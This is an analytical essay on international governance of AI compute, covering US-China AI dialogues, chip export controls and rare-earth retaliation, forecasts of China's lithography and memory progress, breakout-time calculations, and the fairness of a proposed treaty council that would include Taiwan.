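The first official US-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In public, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

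The official dialogue then stopped for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart it when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement but did not mention chips (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected the two sides to discuss cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to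 report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new restrictions on remote access to chips. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent later said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement, VOA reports. As of that meeting, the incident channel existed only in principle, and its scope was unclear (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

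None of the published agendas or outcomes of these meetings included counting chips, limiting their production or inspecting chip factories. China raised export controls in Geneva, but those restrict who may buy chips rather than how many are made. Neither government published a detailed agenda for Shenzhen, so the leaders may have discussed more in private.

### Are chip controls a poor bargaining chip?

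*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Washington overrates its leverage because smugglers evade the controls and developers can improve models with better algorithms instead of more chips. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a much lower price than American rivals. It adds that countries also compete to spread AI through their economies, for which smaller models are often good enough. It recommends combining limits on training with controls on who may use models and rent cloud computing, because evading all of these is harder than evading one.

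FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, replies that controls can be powerful without being perfect. It argues that if they delay China's progress and raise its costs, they also give the United States time to improve enforcement. FDD rejects the claim that controls created China's chip industry, because Beijing has subsidised the industry heavily since 2014. Those subsidies predate the controls, so the controls did not start China's effort, but they may have accelerated it.

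Chip supply gives leverage in negotiations as long as access is worth more to a government than the burden of complying plus whatever it could get without an agreement. Smuggling reduces that margin, but it would have to be very large to eliminate the margin by itself. Because better algorithms help everyone who has chips, access stays valuable to a government that wants to keep up with the leaders. Chip supply is weaker leverage over a government that wants a single dangerous capability, since better algorithms may eventually let it reach that capability with the chips it already has.

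Chatham House's complaint that American policy is erratic is more damaging. It notes that Trump relaxed the controls on some chips while Congress was trying to tighten others. Stricter enforcement would not make American promises more believable. The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms added to the doubt. A president can offer to license more chips, but a law such as the MATCH Act could prevent him from offering equipment.

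### Rare earths and retaliation

A supplier will carry out a threat only if the result outweighs the lost sales and the retaliation. China can retaliate because it dominates production of several materials that other countries' industries need. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to American estimates for 2025 in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

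Beijing has used this position several times. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to wider American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in powerful magnets. Exports fell so sharply that several car production lines in the United States and Europe shut down, according to S&P Global (2026). The dispute over American tariffs thus hurt European carmakers, and in a chip dispute China could again put pressure on supplier states through their other industries.

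In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded in October with broad export controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures in a truce later that month. China also suspended the minerals ban for a year and has since extended that suspension to 27 January 2027. The pause on the additional rare-earth controls runs to 10 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund as saying that China's general licensing rules and its ban on exports for American military use remain in force.

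Retaliation also hurts China. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing badly needs to stop the spiral of new export controls and should hold back on rare earths for now. After the American rule of 16 November, China threatened countermeasures but extended the minerals suspension eight days later. Each side can hurt the other, and both have so far preferred to keep the truce. This mutual dependence makes it hard to impose a compute limit on China by threatening its chip supply, but it could help preserve a limit that both had accepted, because either side would lose something by leaving.

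### Trading controls that protect national security

American law creates another difficulty. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to restrict exports for national security or for specific foreign-policy aims such as human rights. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the United States did not previously use these controls as bargaining leverage. It makes little sense to sell a chip that would strengthen a hostile army in return for soybean purchases, and the government had weak grounds for restricting a chip that wouldn't. Brookings recommends keeping talks about AI risks free of concessions and discussing export controls separately.

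Both governments have traded such measures. The 2025 truce exchanged the American rule on subsidiaries for China's rare-earth controls. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) says the mineral controls safeguard national security, but presents their suspension as a sign of goodwill. In a statement published by the American non-profit NCUSCR (2025), delegates to an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue in October 2025 also regarded the Entity List and rare earths as matters for negotiation.

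Trading chips for inspections is easier to defend than trading them for something unrelated to security, such as soybeans. Inspections reduce the danger that justified the export controls, because they show where the chips are and perhaps what they compute. H200 sales lack this protection, since American officials struggle to audit the licence conditions once the chips are in China. Washington could offer to license chips only for declared data centres that admit inspectors, though Beijing might refuse. Relaxing the controls on those terms would be consistent with the law's purpose, because the risk would have fallen.

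### When a sanction encourages compliance

To deter violations, suppliers must cut off violators and keep supplying everyone else. Let *q* be the chance that a violator loses access, *r* the chance that a compliant state loses it anyway, and V the gain from cheating. A state does better by complying if

(*q* − *r*) × A > V.

In the worked case, A is $2 billion, and suppose a state would gain $0.8 billion by cheating. If suppliers cut off 80 percent of violators and wrongly cut off 10 percent of compliant states, the left side is (0.8 − 0.1) × $2 billion, or $1.4 billion. That exceeds the gain from cheating, so the state does better to comply. If suppliers also withhold chips in trade disputes, so that half of compliant states lose access, the left side falls to (0.8 − 0.5) × $2 billion, or $0.6 billion, and the state does better to cheat. The United States can therefore weaken an AI agreement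 by using the same chips to win concessions on farm exports or tariffs.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal failed after the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Before the withdrawal, IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019.

A clear finding of violation keeps *r* low. The inspectorate should make the finding, because a target could dismiss a supplier's own accusation as a pretext. The test for a violation should also be narrow. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would allow protective action against any actor "credibly moving towards" superintelligence, which leaves room for honest disagreement and for abuse. A narrower test for chip sanctions could be whether a state has failed to account for more than a fixed number of chips within, say, ten days. Suppliers could pause new deliveries during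 those ten days and impose the full sanction only after the finding.

A state that has permanently lost access to chips has no further reason to comply and a strong reason to build its own industry, so the finding should also list what would end the sanction. The state might have to surrender the missing chips or prove they were destroyed, admit inspectors to the site they came from, and pass three monthly checks. Suppliers would then resume deliveries without adding demands about trade. For the United States to make that promise, Congress would probably have to write it into law, with controls that lapse when the inspectorate certifies compliance. The present truce is extended two months at a time, which is too short for a government planning a data centre that will run for years.

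## How quickly supplier leverage decays

A country that can make its own AI chips has little reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for imported ones. Supplier states will therefore lose leverage over China as its chip industry improves, faster at some production stages than at others. Announcements of Chinese advances are a poor guide to how much leverage remains. A prototype shows only that a machine or process can work. It reaches working production when factories use it to make chips for sale, and competitive volume when China can make enough, at a tolerable cost, to replace imports. Only then can China do without foreign suppliers.

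### Lithography machines

China has a prototype EUV machine but doesn't yet make chips with it. Engineers completed the prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, and it generates EUV light but hasn't yet exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chinese light sources are also too weak, which limits how many wafers a machine can process an hour. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, whereas ASML's production machines deliver about 600. Beijing wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but Reuters' sources consider 2030 more realistic.

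The prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines and other parts that intermediaries bought second-hand. These parts may be enough for research, but chip factories would need a steady supply of identical machines. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, points out that reverse engineering doesn't transfer the experience needed to integrate, maintain and run such a machine at scale.

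Immersion DUV is further along. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, has begun to manufacture immersion machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to make about five in 2026, compared with the 131 that ASML sold in 2025. The first machines are going to chipmakers for testing, so they are closer to prototypes than to the "mass production" Reuters' source describes. Nobody has published their speed or accuracy. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan, so the Japanese government could interrupt the supply.

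AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China will reach volume production. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, and TSMC first used EUV for 5-nanometre production in 2020, 23 years later. Adding 23 years to 2015, when Beijing made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, and adding them to 2021, when Huawei took a central role, gives 2044. A second method starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which resembles the demonstration tools that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. Those tools were 12 to 14 years from commercial 5-nanometre production, which gives an estimate of 2037 to 2039.

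One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked, they can hire people from ASML, and the state will pay for years of losses. But ASML could rely on suppliers such as Zeiss that were already the best in the world. Chinese firms have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that even older DUV machines need.

UBS, a Swiss bank, compared patents instead and concluded that China is roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The table also includes forecasts by Nick Brown of CTS and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.

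| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2032 to 2038, for large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips | 2037 to 2044, for large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips |
| UBS | High-volume manufacturing in two to five years | No viable alternative within a decade |
| Brown | Not enough suitable machines for a large expansion until into the 2030s | – |
| Patel | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |

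The EUV forecasts are compatible, because ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years. The immersion DUV forecasts differ by up to a decade, partly because a firm can make many machines before chipmakers can use them for 7-nanometre chips. Supplier states can therefore plan on an EUV monopoly into the 2030s, but not on one in immersion DUV.

### Logic, memory and packaging

SMIC already makes leading Chinese logic dies in volume, using imported ASML machines. According to Epoch AI, its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chip. Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent.

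SMIC nevertheless has more logic capacity than Huawei's AI chips need. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each. The formula used earlier gives about 143 dies per wafer, of which about 57 work at a 40 percent yield. Making 1.5 million chips would take about 52,000 wafers, less than a month of SMIC's estimated capacity.

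Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output would be 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times as much. Epoch's forecast of 1.5 million chips is nearly twice the 800,000 that Huawei could make from its target of 1.6 million new dies. Leftover TSMC dies could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The main limit is memory. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's chips use HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC. Another 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use slower memory instead of HBM. China can therefore make HBM, but not in anything near competitive volume. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's computing output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

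Scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is already becoming less of a limit on Huawei. Epoch projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, and that weaker chips will then hold Huawei back more than scarce memory. Substitution for HBM has also made memory less useful to inspectors, because counting HBM would miss half of Huawei's 2026 chips.

Packaging offers suppliers less leverage over China. Most of the tools sold by SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, are for packaging, so foreign governments have fewer machines to withhold at this stage. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by late 2028, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei's partners already package chips with two dies, but they haven't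 shown that they can make much larger packages with few failures, and larger packages waste more silicon and memory when they fail.

### If China keeps importing immersion machines

Brown's paper for CTS, *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage*, examines what the lithography machines already in China could support. It assumes that Chinese firms will learn to replace foreign etching and deposition equipment, which would leave lithography as the limit on production. Brown told ChinaTalk that even if China used every machine for AI chips and made no phone processors, its output would be about a tenth of America's, and that it could not catch up through 2035.

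If China instead continues to import about 90 machines a year, as CTS estimates it did in 2024 and 2025, it might reach parity in AI chipmaking within ten years. Brown presents this as a possibility in scenarios where American production also levels off and China prioritizes AI.

More machines alone wouldn't produce parity. Ten more years of imports would add 900 machines to the present 343, making the fleet 3.6 times as large. If the present fleet could support a tenth of American output, the larger one could support about 36 percent. Slower American growth, better Chinese yields or faster machines would have to close the rest of the gap.

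American growth matters in the first scenario too. CTS estimates that each of China's roughly 270 NXT:1980i machines could support more than 100,000 chips a year, or 27 million in total. If these matched the average performance of Huawei's 2026 chips, they would equal about 16 million H100s, two-thirds of Nvidia's expected output this year. Brown's figure of a tenth therefore seems to depend on American production growing several-fold. That is plausible, because Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, Nvidia alone would reach ten times the Chinese ceiling in about two years.

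China's imports of chipmaking machines may also have slowed. Its share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of that fall may reflect higher sales elsewhere, so the share alone isn't enough to tell how many machines China still buys.

### National chip stocks

October 2026 estimates by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk put China's stock of Chinese-designed chips at about 1 million H100-equivalents and the US stock at more than 30 million. These figures are not fully comparable because the Chinese one excludes Nvidia chips in China and almost another million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies can rent in Southeast Asia.

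ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Zakaria's broader estimate of about 2.7 million, which adds up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign cloud access. A colleague who estimated China's computing workloads instead got 2.8 million. The second estimate only weakly confirms the first, because the colleague already knew Zakaria's figure and conceded that the workload method involved more guesswork.

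Zakaria's figure of more than 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States may be too high. At the growth rate given earlier, Epoch's world total of 20 million in May would have reached about 33 million by October, so Zakaria's figure would leave very few for other countries. It may include chips that American companies own abroad, or Epoch's total may be too low.

The choice of unit adds to the uncertainty. ChinaTalk converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's newer chips can also use faster 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026, depending on the arithmetic format used. An agreement that set national quotas would first have to choose a unit.

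### Does denial delay China or speed substitution?

Supporters of denial argue that China would seek independence whatever its suppliers did. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that the Made in China 2025 plan already aimed for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. IFP expects Beijing to use purchasing rules to sustain demand for domestic chips regardless of American policy. CFR concludes that Huawei's weak output is evidence that the controls are working, though Huawei might also have fallen short without them.

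Denial could plausibly speed substitution, as its opponents argue. Toolmakers improve their machines by testing them on real wafers, and chipmakers don't want to risk wafers on an inferior machine while they can buy from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its factory. A ban on imports would give domestic toolmakers the customers they lack. But Beijing has begun to create those customers itself, by requiring chipmakers to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment in new factory capacity from the end of 2025.

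*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) raises a separate objection to the MATCH Act's limits on servicing. Its pseudonymous author, whom Hindustan Times describes as a lithography veteran, expects that if ASML stopped servicing the roughly 350 machines in China, Aishengna would take them over. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the national-security case for the restrictions was getting harder to make and that they were economically motivated, according to TNW. He also said that year that China was 10 to 15 years behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). In neither remark did he predict what tighter restrictions would do, and ASML earns money from sales to China.

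Denying China EUV lithography machines does not seem to have greatly sped up its development of substitutes. The Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, while China could buy most immersion machines until 2023. The AI Futures Project matches China's 2025 immersion prototype to ASML's machines of about 2007 and its EUV prototype to those of 2006 to 2008, which puts China about 18 years behind in both. The comparison is rough because these matches are judgements and the two programmes may share engineers.

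Evidence from other equipment supports the opposite view. Domestic firms supplied 35 percent of the equipment Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, as American controls tightened. The share passed 40 percent for etching and deposition but was 18 percent for lithography. Restricting exports probably speeds the adoption of domestic machines where usable ones exist, and does much less where they don't. Subsidies rose over the same period, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the controls.

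Even if denying exports greatly accelerated China's domestic production of immersion lithography machines, that production might not make up for the lost imports within ten years. Suppose China would otherwise import 90 machines a year from 2027 to 2036. If denial brought domestic mass production forward to 2032, Chinese firms would have five years to replace those 900 imports with comparable machines. They would need to build 180 a year, more than ASML sold worldwide in 2025. Denial could still leave China with a stronger industry after 2036.

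Aishengna's orders could provide better evidence. If SMIC put Aishengna's machines into production while it could still buy from ASML, substitution would not depend on cutting off ASML's supply. If orders and usable wafers increased only after a ban, in factories that had previously refused the machines, the ban's opponents would have a much stronger case. Governments would need monthly data on machines in production, wafers exposed and yields, because prototype announcements would be consistent with either view.

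### Falling thresholds

Supplier leverage also decays when nobody builds a new machine, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given capability requires. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a threshold of 16 H100s must fall after *t* years to

16 ÷ *g*ᵗ

to guard against the same capability. At the threefold rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, it falls to about 5 after one year and 2 after two. Their figure dates from 2024 and is uncertain, so the table includes slower and faster rates.

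| Annual gain in efficiency | Threshold after one year | After two years | Time until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 4 | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 5-fold | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 years |

A threshold below one chip would require governments to register every AI chip, and then gaming processors as well. More powerful chips would reach that point sooner. A B300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so at the threefold rate a single B300 would exceed the threshold after about 20 months.

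Counting chips also gets harder. If 1,000 diverted chips are enough to matter today, 333 will be enough next year. If chip output grows 2.5-fold in that year, the share of production that inspectors can tolerate losing falls by a factor of 7.5. At those rates, the tolerable loss of 0.01 percent calculated earlier would fall below 0.0002 percent in two years.

An agreement could slow the decay of supplier leverage by restricting research into more efficient training, but a new algorithm would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a new factory.

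### Breakout time

A state that leaves an agreement can use the chips it already has, make more, or do both. Suppose it has S chips and, after a delay of L days, its factories add P chips a day. By day *t* it has accumulated

S*t* + ½P(*t* − L)²

chip-days of computing, where the second term counts only once *t* exceeds L. At the speed used earlier, 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 11.6 million chip-days. That is ten times Belfield's threshold for the largest runs.

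The table assumes the factories produce 2,400 H100-equivalents a day, close to Epoch's estimate for Huawei in 2026. It also assumes the state can use every chip on the same run at once, so real times would be longer.

| What the state has when it leaves | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 million chips and no factories | 12 days |
| 100,000 chips and no factories | 116 days |
| 100,000 chips and factories already shipping | 65 days |
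| No chips, and idle factories with stored dies and memory | 154 days |
| No chips, and idle factories starting from blank wafers | 210 days |

Existing chips matter more than factories over such short periods. Doubling the stock halves the time needed for the run, but doubling the output of restarted factories only cuts production time after the first delivery from 98 days to 69. If a state with 100,000 chips restarted its factories from blank wafers, the first new chips would arrive in the sixteenth week, about four days before the existing chips would have finished the run on their own. A production limit therefore lengthens breakout time mainly by keeping stocks small, and inspectors should count stored dies and HBM as part of the stock.

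Spare factory capacity matters more to a state that wants a large advantage over several years. If a cap holds factories to a fifth of their capacity, they can still increase output fivefold. Members could reduce this risk by dismantling idle production lines or sealing key machines, but they would then take longer to recover from a genuine shortage.

Algorithmic progress shortens all the times that depend on existing chips. With a threefold annual gain, the state with 100,000 chips would need 116 days now, 39 a year later and 13 the year after. China has roughly 1 million H100-equivalents of its own chips, which would in principle be enough for the 12-day case today. In practice, many companies own these chips and use them for other work, and Huawei's software uses its hardware less efficiently than Nvidia's does. Still, withholding new chips can't give the world a long warning of a Chinese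 breakout, because China already has too many.

### What remains when a chokepoint is lost

Suppliers would keep different amounts of leverage over the three kinds of computing power that Brown distinguishes. They can cut off access to rented chips at any time. They have leverage over exported chips until delivery, and very little over chips that China makes with its own supply chain.

| Lost chokepoint | What stops working | What survives |
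|---|---|---|
| HBM | Limiting Chinese AI chips by withholding memory | Memory records as a check on packagers in member states |
| Immersion DUV | Using machine sales and servicing to restrict China's expansion | A register of foreign-made machines, wherever inspectors can still visit |
| EUV | Keeping China at roughly 5 nanometres and above | Inspections, if China has agreed to them |

Inspections still work after a supplier loses its monopoly because they depend on consent. An inspector with a right to enter SMIC's factories can count wafers whether the lithography machine came from ASML or Aishengna. But inspectors have more sites to visit once the monopoly is gone. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own factories and that export controls don't cover all of them.

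Leverage over states without a chip industry should last longer than leverage over China. IFP expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand, so Huawei would have few chips to offer Malaysia or the Gulf states unless Beijing decided to win customers abroad by leaving its own developers with fewer chips.

Leverage over China from foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably decay first. By 2028 China could be making much more of its own HBM, which would weaken any South Korean or American threat to withhold it. The Netherlands might keep its leverage through EUV lithography for another decade. Supplier countries that want inspectors admitted to Chinese factories would do better to offer HBM in exchange now than in later talks.

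## Whether a few states may control access to AI compute

Suppliers may keep some of this leverage for a decade, but having it doesn't entitle them to decide which countries can use AI. Whether they may do so depends on whether states have agreed to follow the rules and whether the rules are fair, meaning that they apply equally to everyone, including the states that wrote them. Even a fair and accepted rule would be hard to justify if it gave some governments great power and prevented little harm.

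These tests can conflict. If AI could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, good results might justify overriding a government that refused to cooperate. A supplier country that only wants to protect its companies' lead could not use this justification.

### Consent, fairness and results under three arrangements

In an allied export regime, only the sellers agree to the rules. This is usually unobjectionable, because a state may normally refuse to sell. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't bind a state that hasn't accepted it, but a refusal to sell chips doesn't formally bind anyone. But at a chokepoint, a buyer with no other supplier must meet the sellers' conditions or go without chips.

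A council of the United States and China would include the two leading AI developers, so it could restrain both. But other states would live under rules they couldn't change. Under a near-universal treaty, each state would ratify the rules for itself. The main objection to such a treaty is delay. Scher and colleagues note that START, a US-Soviet treaty on nuclear arms, took nine years of intermittent negotiation with only two parties.

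| | Allied export regime | US-China council | Near-universal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Sellers agree, but buyers may have no choice | Two states write the rules and others can only accept them | Each state ratifies, perhaps under pressure |
| Fairness | Allies get better terms than rivals | Limits are equal, but power over them is not | Depends on how members share votes |
| Results | Quick to start, but no inspections in China | Restrains both leading developers unless they deadlock | Widest coverage, but slow to negotiate |

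A small group drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it won wide consent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other governments proposed changes. Mexico obtained stronger wording on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. The treaty opened for signature less than a year after the drafts were presented. The United States and China could likewise write the first draft of a chip agreement without keeping permanent control of it.

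### The Executive Council

The MIRI draft would let a few states control access to AI compute. Its Executive Council, at first made up of just two states, appoints the head of the inspectorate, sets the budget and judges disputes. It can also amend the agreement for every member, whereas an amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Other members may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

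Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as faster and more realistic. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone paused AI development, and that the next competitor might need a couple of years if both countries paused. A halt therefore has to start with these two countries and spread quickly. The Council can also respond to new technology faster if fewer states must approve a change. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues would let them negotiate with other powerful states over further seats.

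The Council's voting rule makes it less effective than this argument suggests. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every Council member, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, it takes a three-quarters majority to stop an inspection. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, but intelligence doesn't give inspectors the right to enter a building.

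Supplier states would have good reason to object. The Council could forbid ASML to sell a machine to Intel, or limit how many AI chips TSMC and Samsung make, without a Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean vote. The Dutch government, which regards export control as a matter of national sovereignty, would be handing that control to two foreign powers. But the suppliers could demand seats on the Council in return for joining, because the inspectorate would need their factories and records.

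Adding seats need not make the Council much slower. Suppose, as in the earlier example of quotas, that each member independently approves 80 percent of proposals. If the Council had two members and both had to agree, 64 percent would pass. If five more states joined and all seven had to agree, only 21 percent would pass. But if the United States and China kept their vetoes and at least three of the other five had to agree, 60 percent would pass. The five could be the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and two states elected by countries without chip industries.

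Real votes wouldn't be independent, since allies often vote together, but the example shows that the voting rule can matter more than the number of seats. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the inspectorate change training limits and cluster sizes immediately, for up to 30 days, before the Council has to approve the change. A council of seven could meet within that time.

### Inspecting Taiwan's factories

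Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and few governments recognise it as a state. If Taiwan signed the agreement as a state, China would probably refuse to join. If China signed on Taiwan's behalf, Taiwan would have to accept some Chinese authority over TSMC.

Nuclear inspections suggest one way an agreement on AI compute could cover Taiwan without making it a party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan admits inspectors under a trilateral agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it isn't a party to the NPT. That agreement dates from 1971, the year the IAEA recognised Beijing as China's government. The inspections have continued even though the agency lists the island as "Taiwan, China", a name Taipei rejects.

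This arrangement would get inspectors into TSMC but would not give Taiwan a vote. The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific is a better model. Its founding convention lets a "fishing entity" accept the rules and take part in decisions, so Taiwan sits on the commission alongside China under the name Chinese Taipei. Taiwan also belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which admits customs territories that run their own trade policy. A chip agreement could admit any "chip-producing jurisdiction" that regulates its own factories, and state that membership does not affect sovereignty claims. Taiwan would then count as a member under the draft's trade rules.

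TSMC's secrets would still need protection from China. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectorate must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If that included TSMC's production logs and the number of working dies per lot, Chinese officials could learn much that would help SMIC. It would be safer to keep raw records in Taiwan and send both governments only the number of finished chips of each model and any discrepancies inspectors couldn't explain.

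The draft's rules on force are a greater danger to Taiwan. Article XII lets a member use "Protective Actions", including seizures and military strikes, as a last resort against anyone who appears to be developing superintelligence. Under the article, these actions may not include annexation or regime change, and other members should not retaliate against a measured action. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so China could veto a finding against itself. China could claim that Taiwan was hiding a cluster of AI chips and use the claim as a pretext for a blockade.

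Taiwan would be unwise to join on those terms. The agreement could instead authorize force only after inspectors had visited the site and a majority of the Council, excluding the accuser, had voted for action. On a two-member Council, excluding the accuser would leave one member to decide alone, which is another reason to enlarge it.

### The non-proliferation bargain

The NPT has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which all tested a bomb before 1967 and still have nuclear weapons.

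Several governments considered this division unfair. India never signed, and Brazil stayed out until 1998. India and Pakistan later tested nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Even so, historians generally credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states. Most states evidently preferred an unequal treaty to none, but some large ones did not.

The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it forbids everyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. But it also preserves the existing American and Chinese lead. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 AI models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for new training. American and Chinese companies own most of these models and could keep using them, while a country that had none could not train its own. Anyone can download many of these models, which reduces the inequality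 but doesn't remove it.

Suppose a Kenyan university wants to improve a downloaded model's Swahili. The extra training takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about two weeks on 16 H100s. This is well within the draft's 10²³ limit for retraining old models, but any run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspector could refuse. Kenya's government could complain only to the Council, where the same two countries would decide.

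The draft also doesn't guarantee anyone chips. Its presumption of approval doesn't oblige any company to sell, and the richest buyers could take the whole supply under a production cap. The IAEA faced a similar problem with reactor fuel, which suppliers might withhold in a political dispute. It set up a reserve in Kazakhstan so that states that comply with its safeguards can buy fuel if their normal supply fails.

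An AI agreement could reserve 1 percent of new chips in the same way. At the rate of the year to May 2026, this would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents a year. If the reserve were divided equally among 100 states, each would get 1,400, and anyone who diverted one state's share could break the draft's training limit in about eight days. Keeping the chips in a few shared data centres would therefore be safer. This also fits the findings of Harack and colleagues, who think that states can already verify how pooled resources are used, but that sending chips to another country works only if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse.

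Shared computing centres would need hosts that other users trusted. If every centre were in the United States or China, either government could cut off a user during a dispute. Placing centres in countries such as Kenya, Brazil and India would spread that power, and users could check a published schedule of computing time to see whether a host favoured its own researchers.

### Exclusive groupings and states without chip industries

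China presents itself as the defender of such states. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by objecting to closed, exclusive groups and to dividing countries by ideology (VOA, 2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. The State Department had earlier said that the wider Pax Silica initiative was meant to reduce dependence on coercive suppliers, not to isolate any country.

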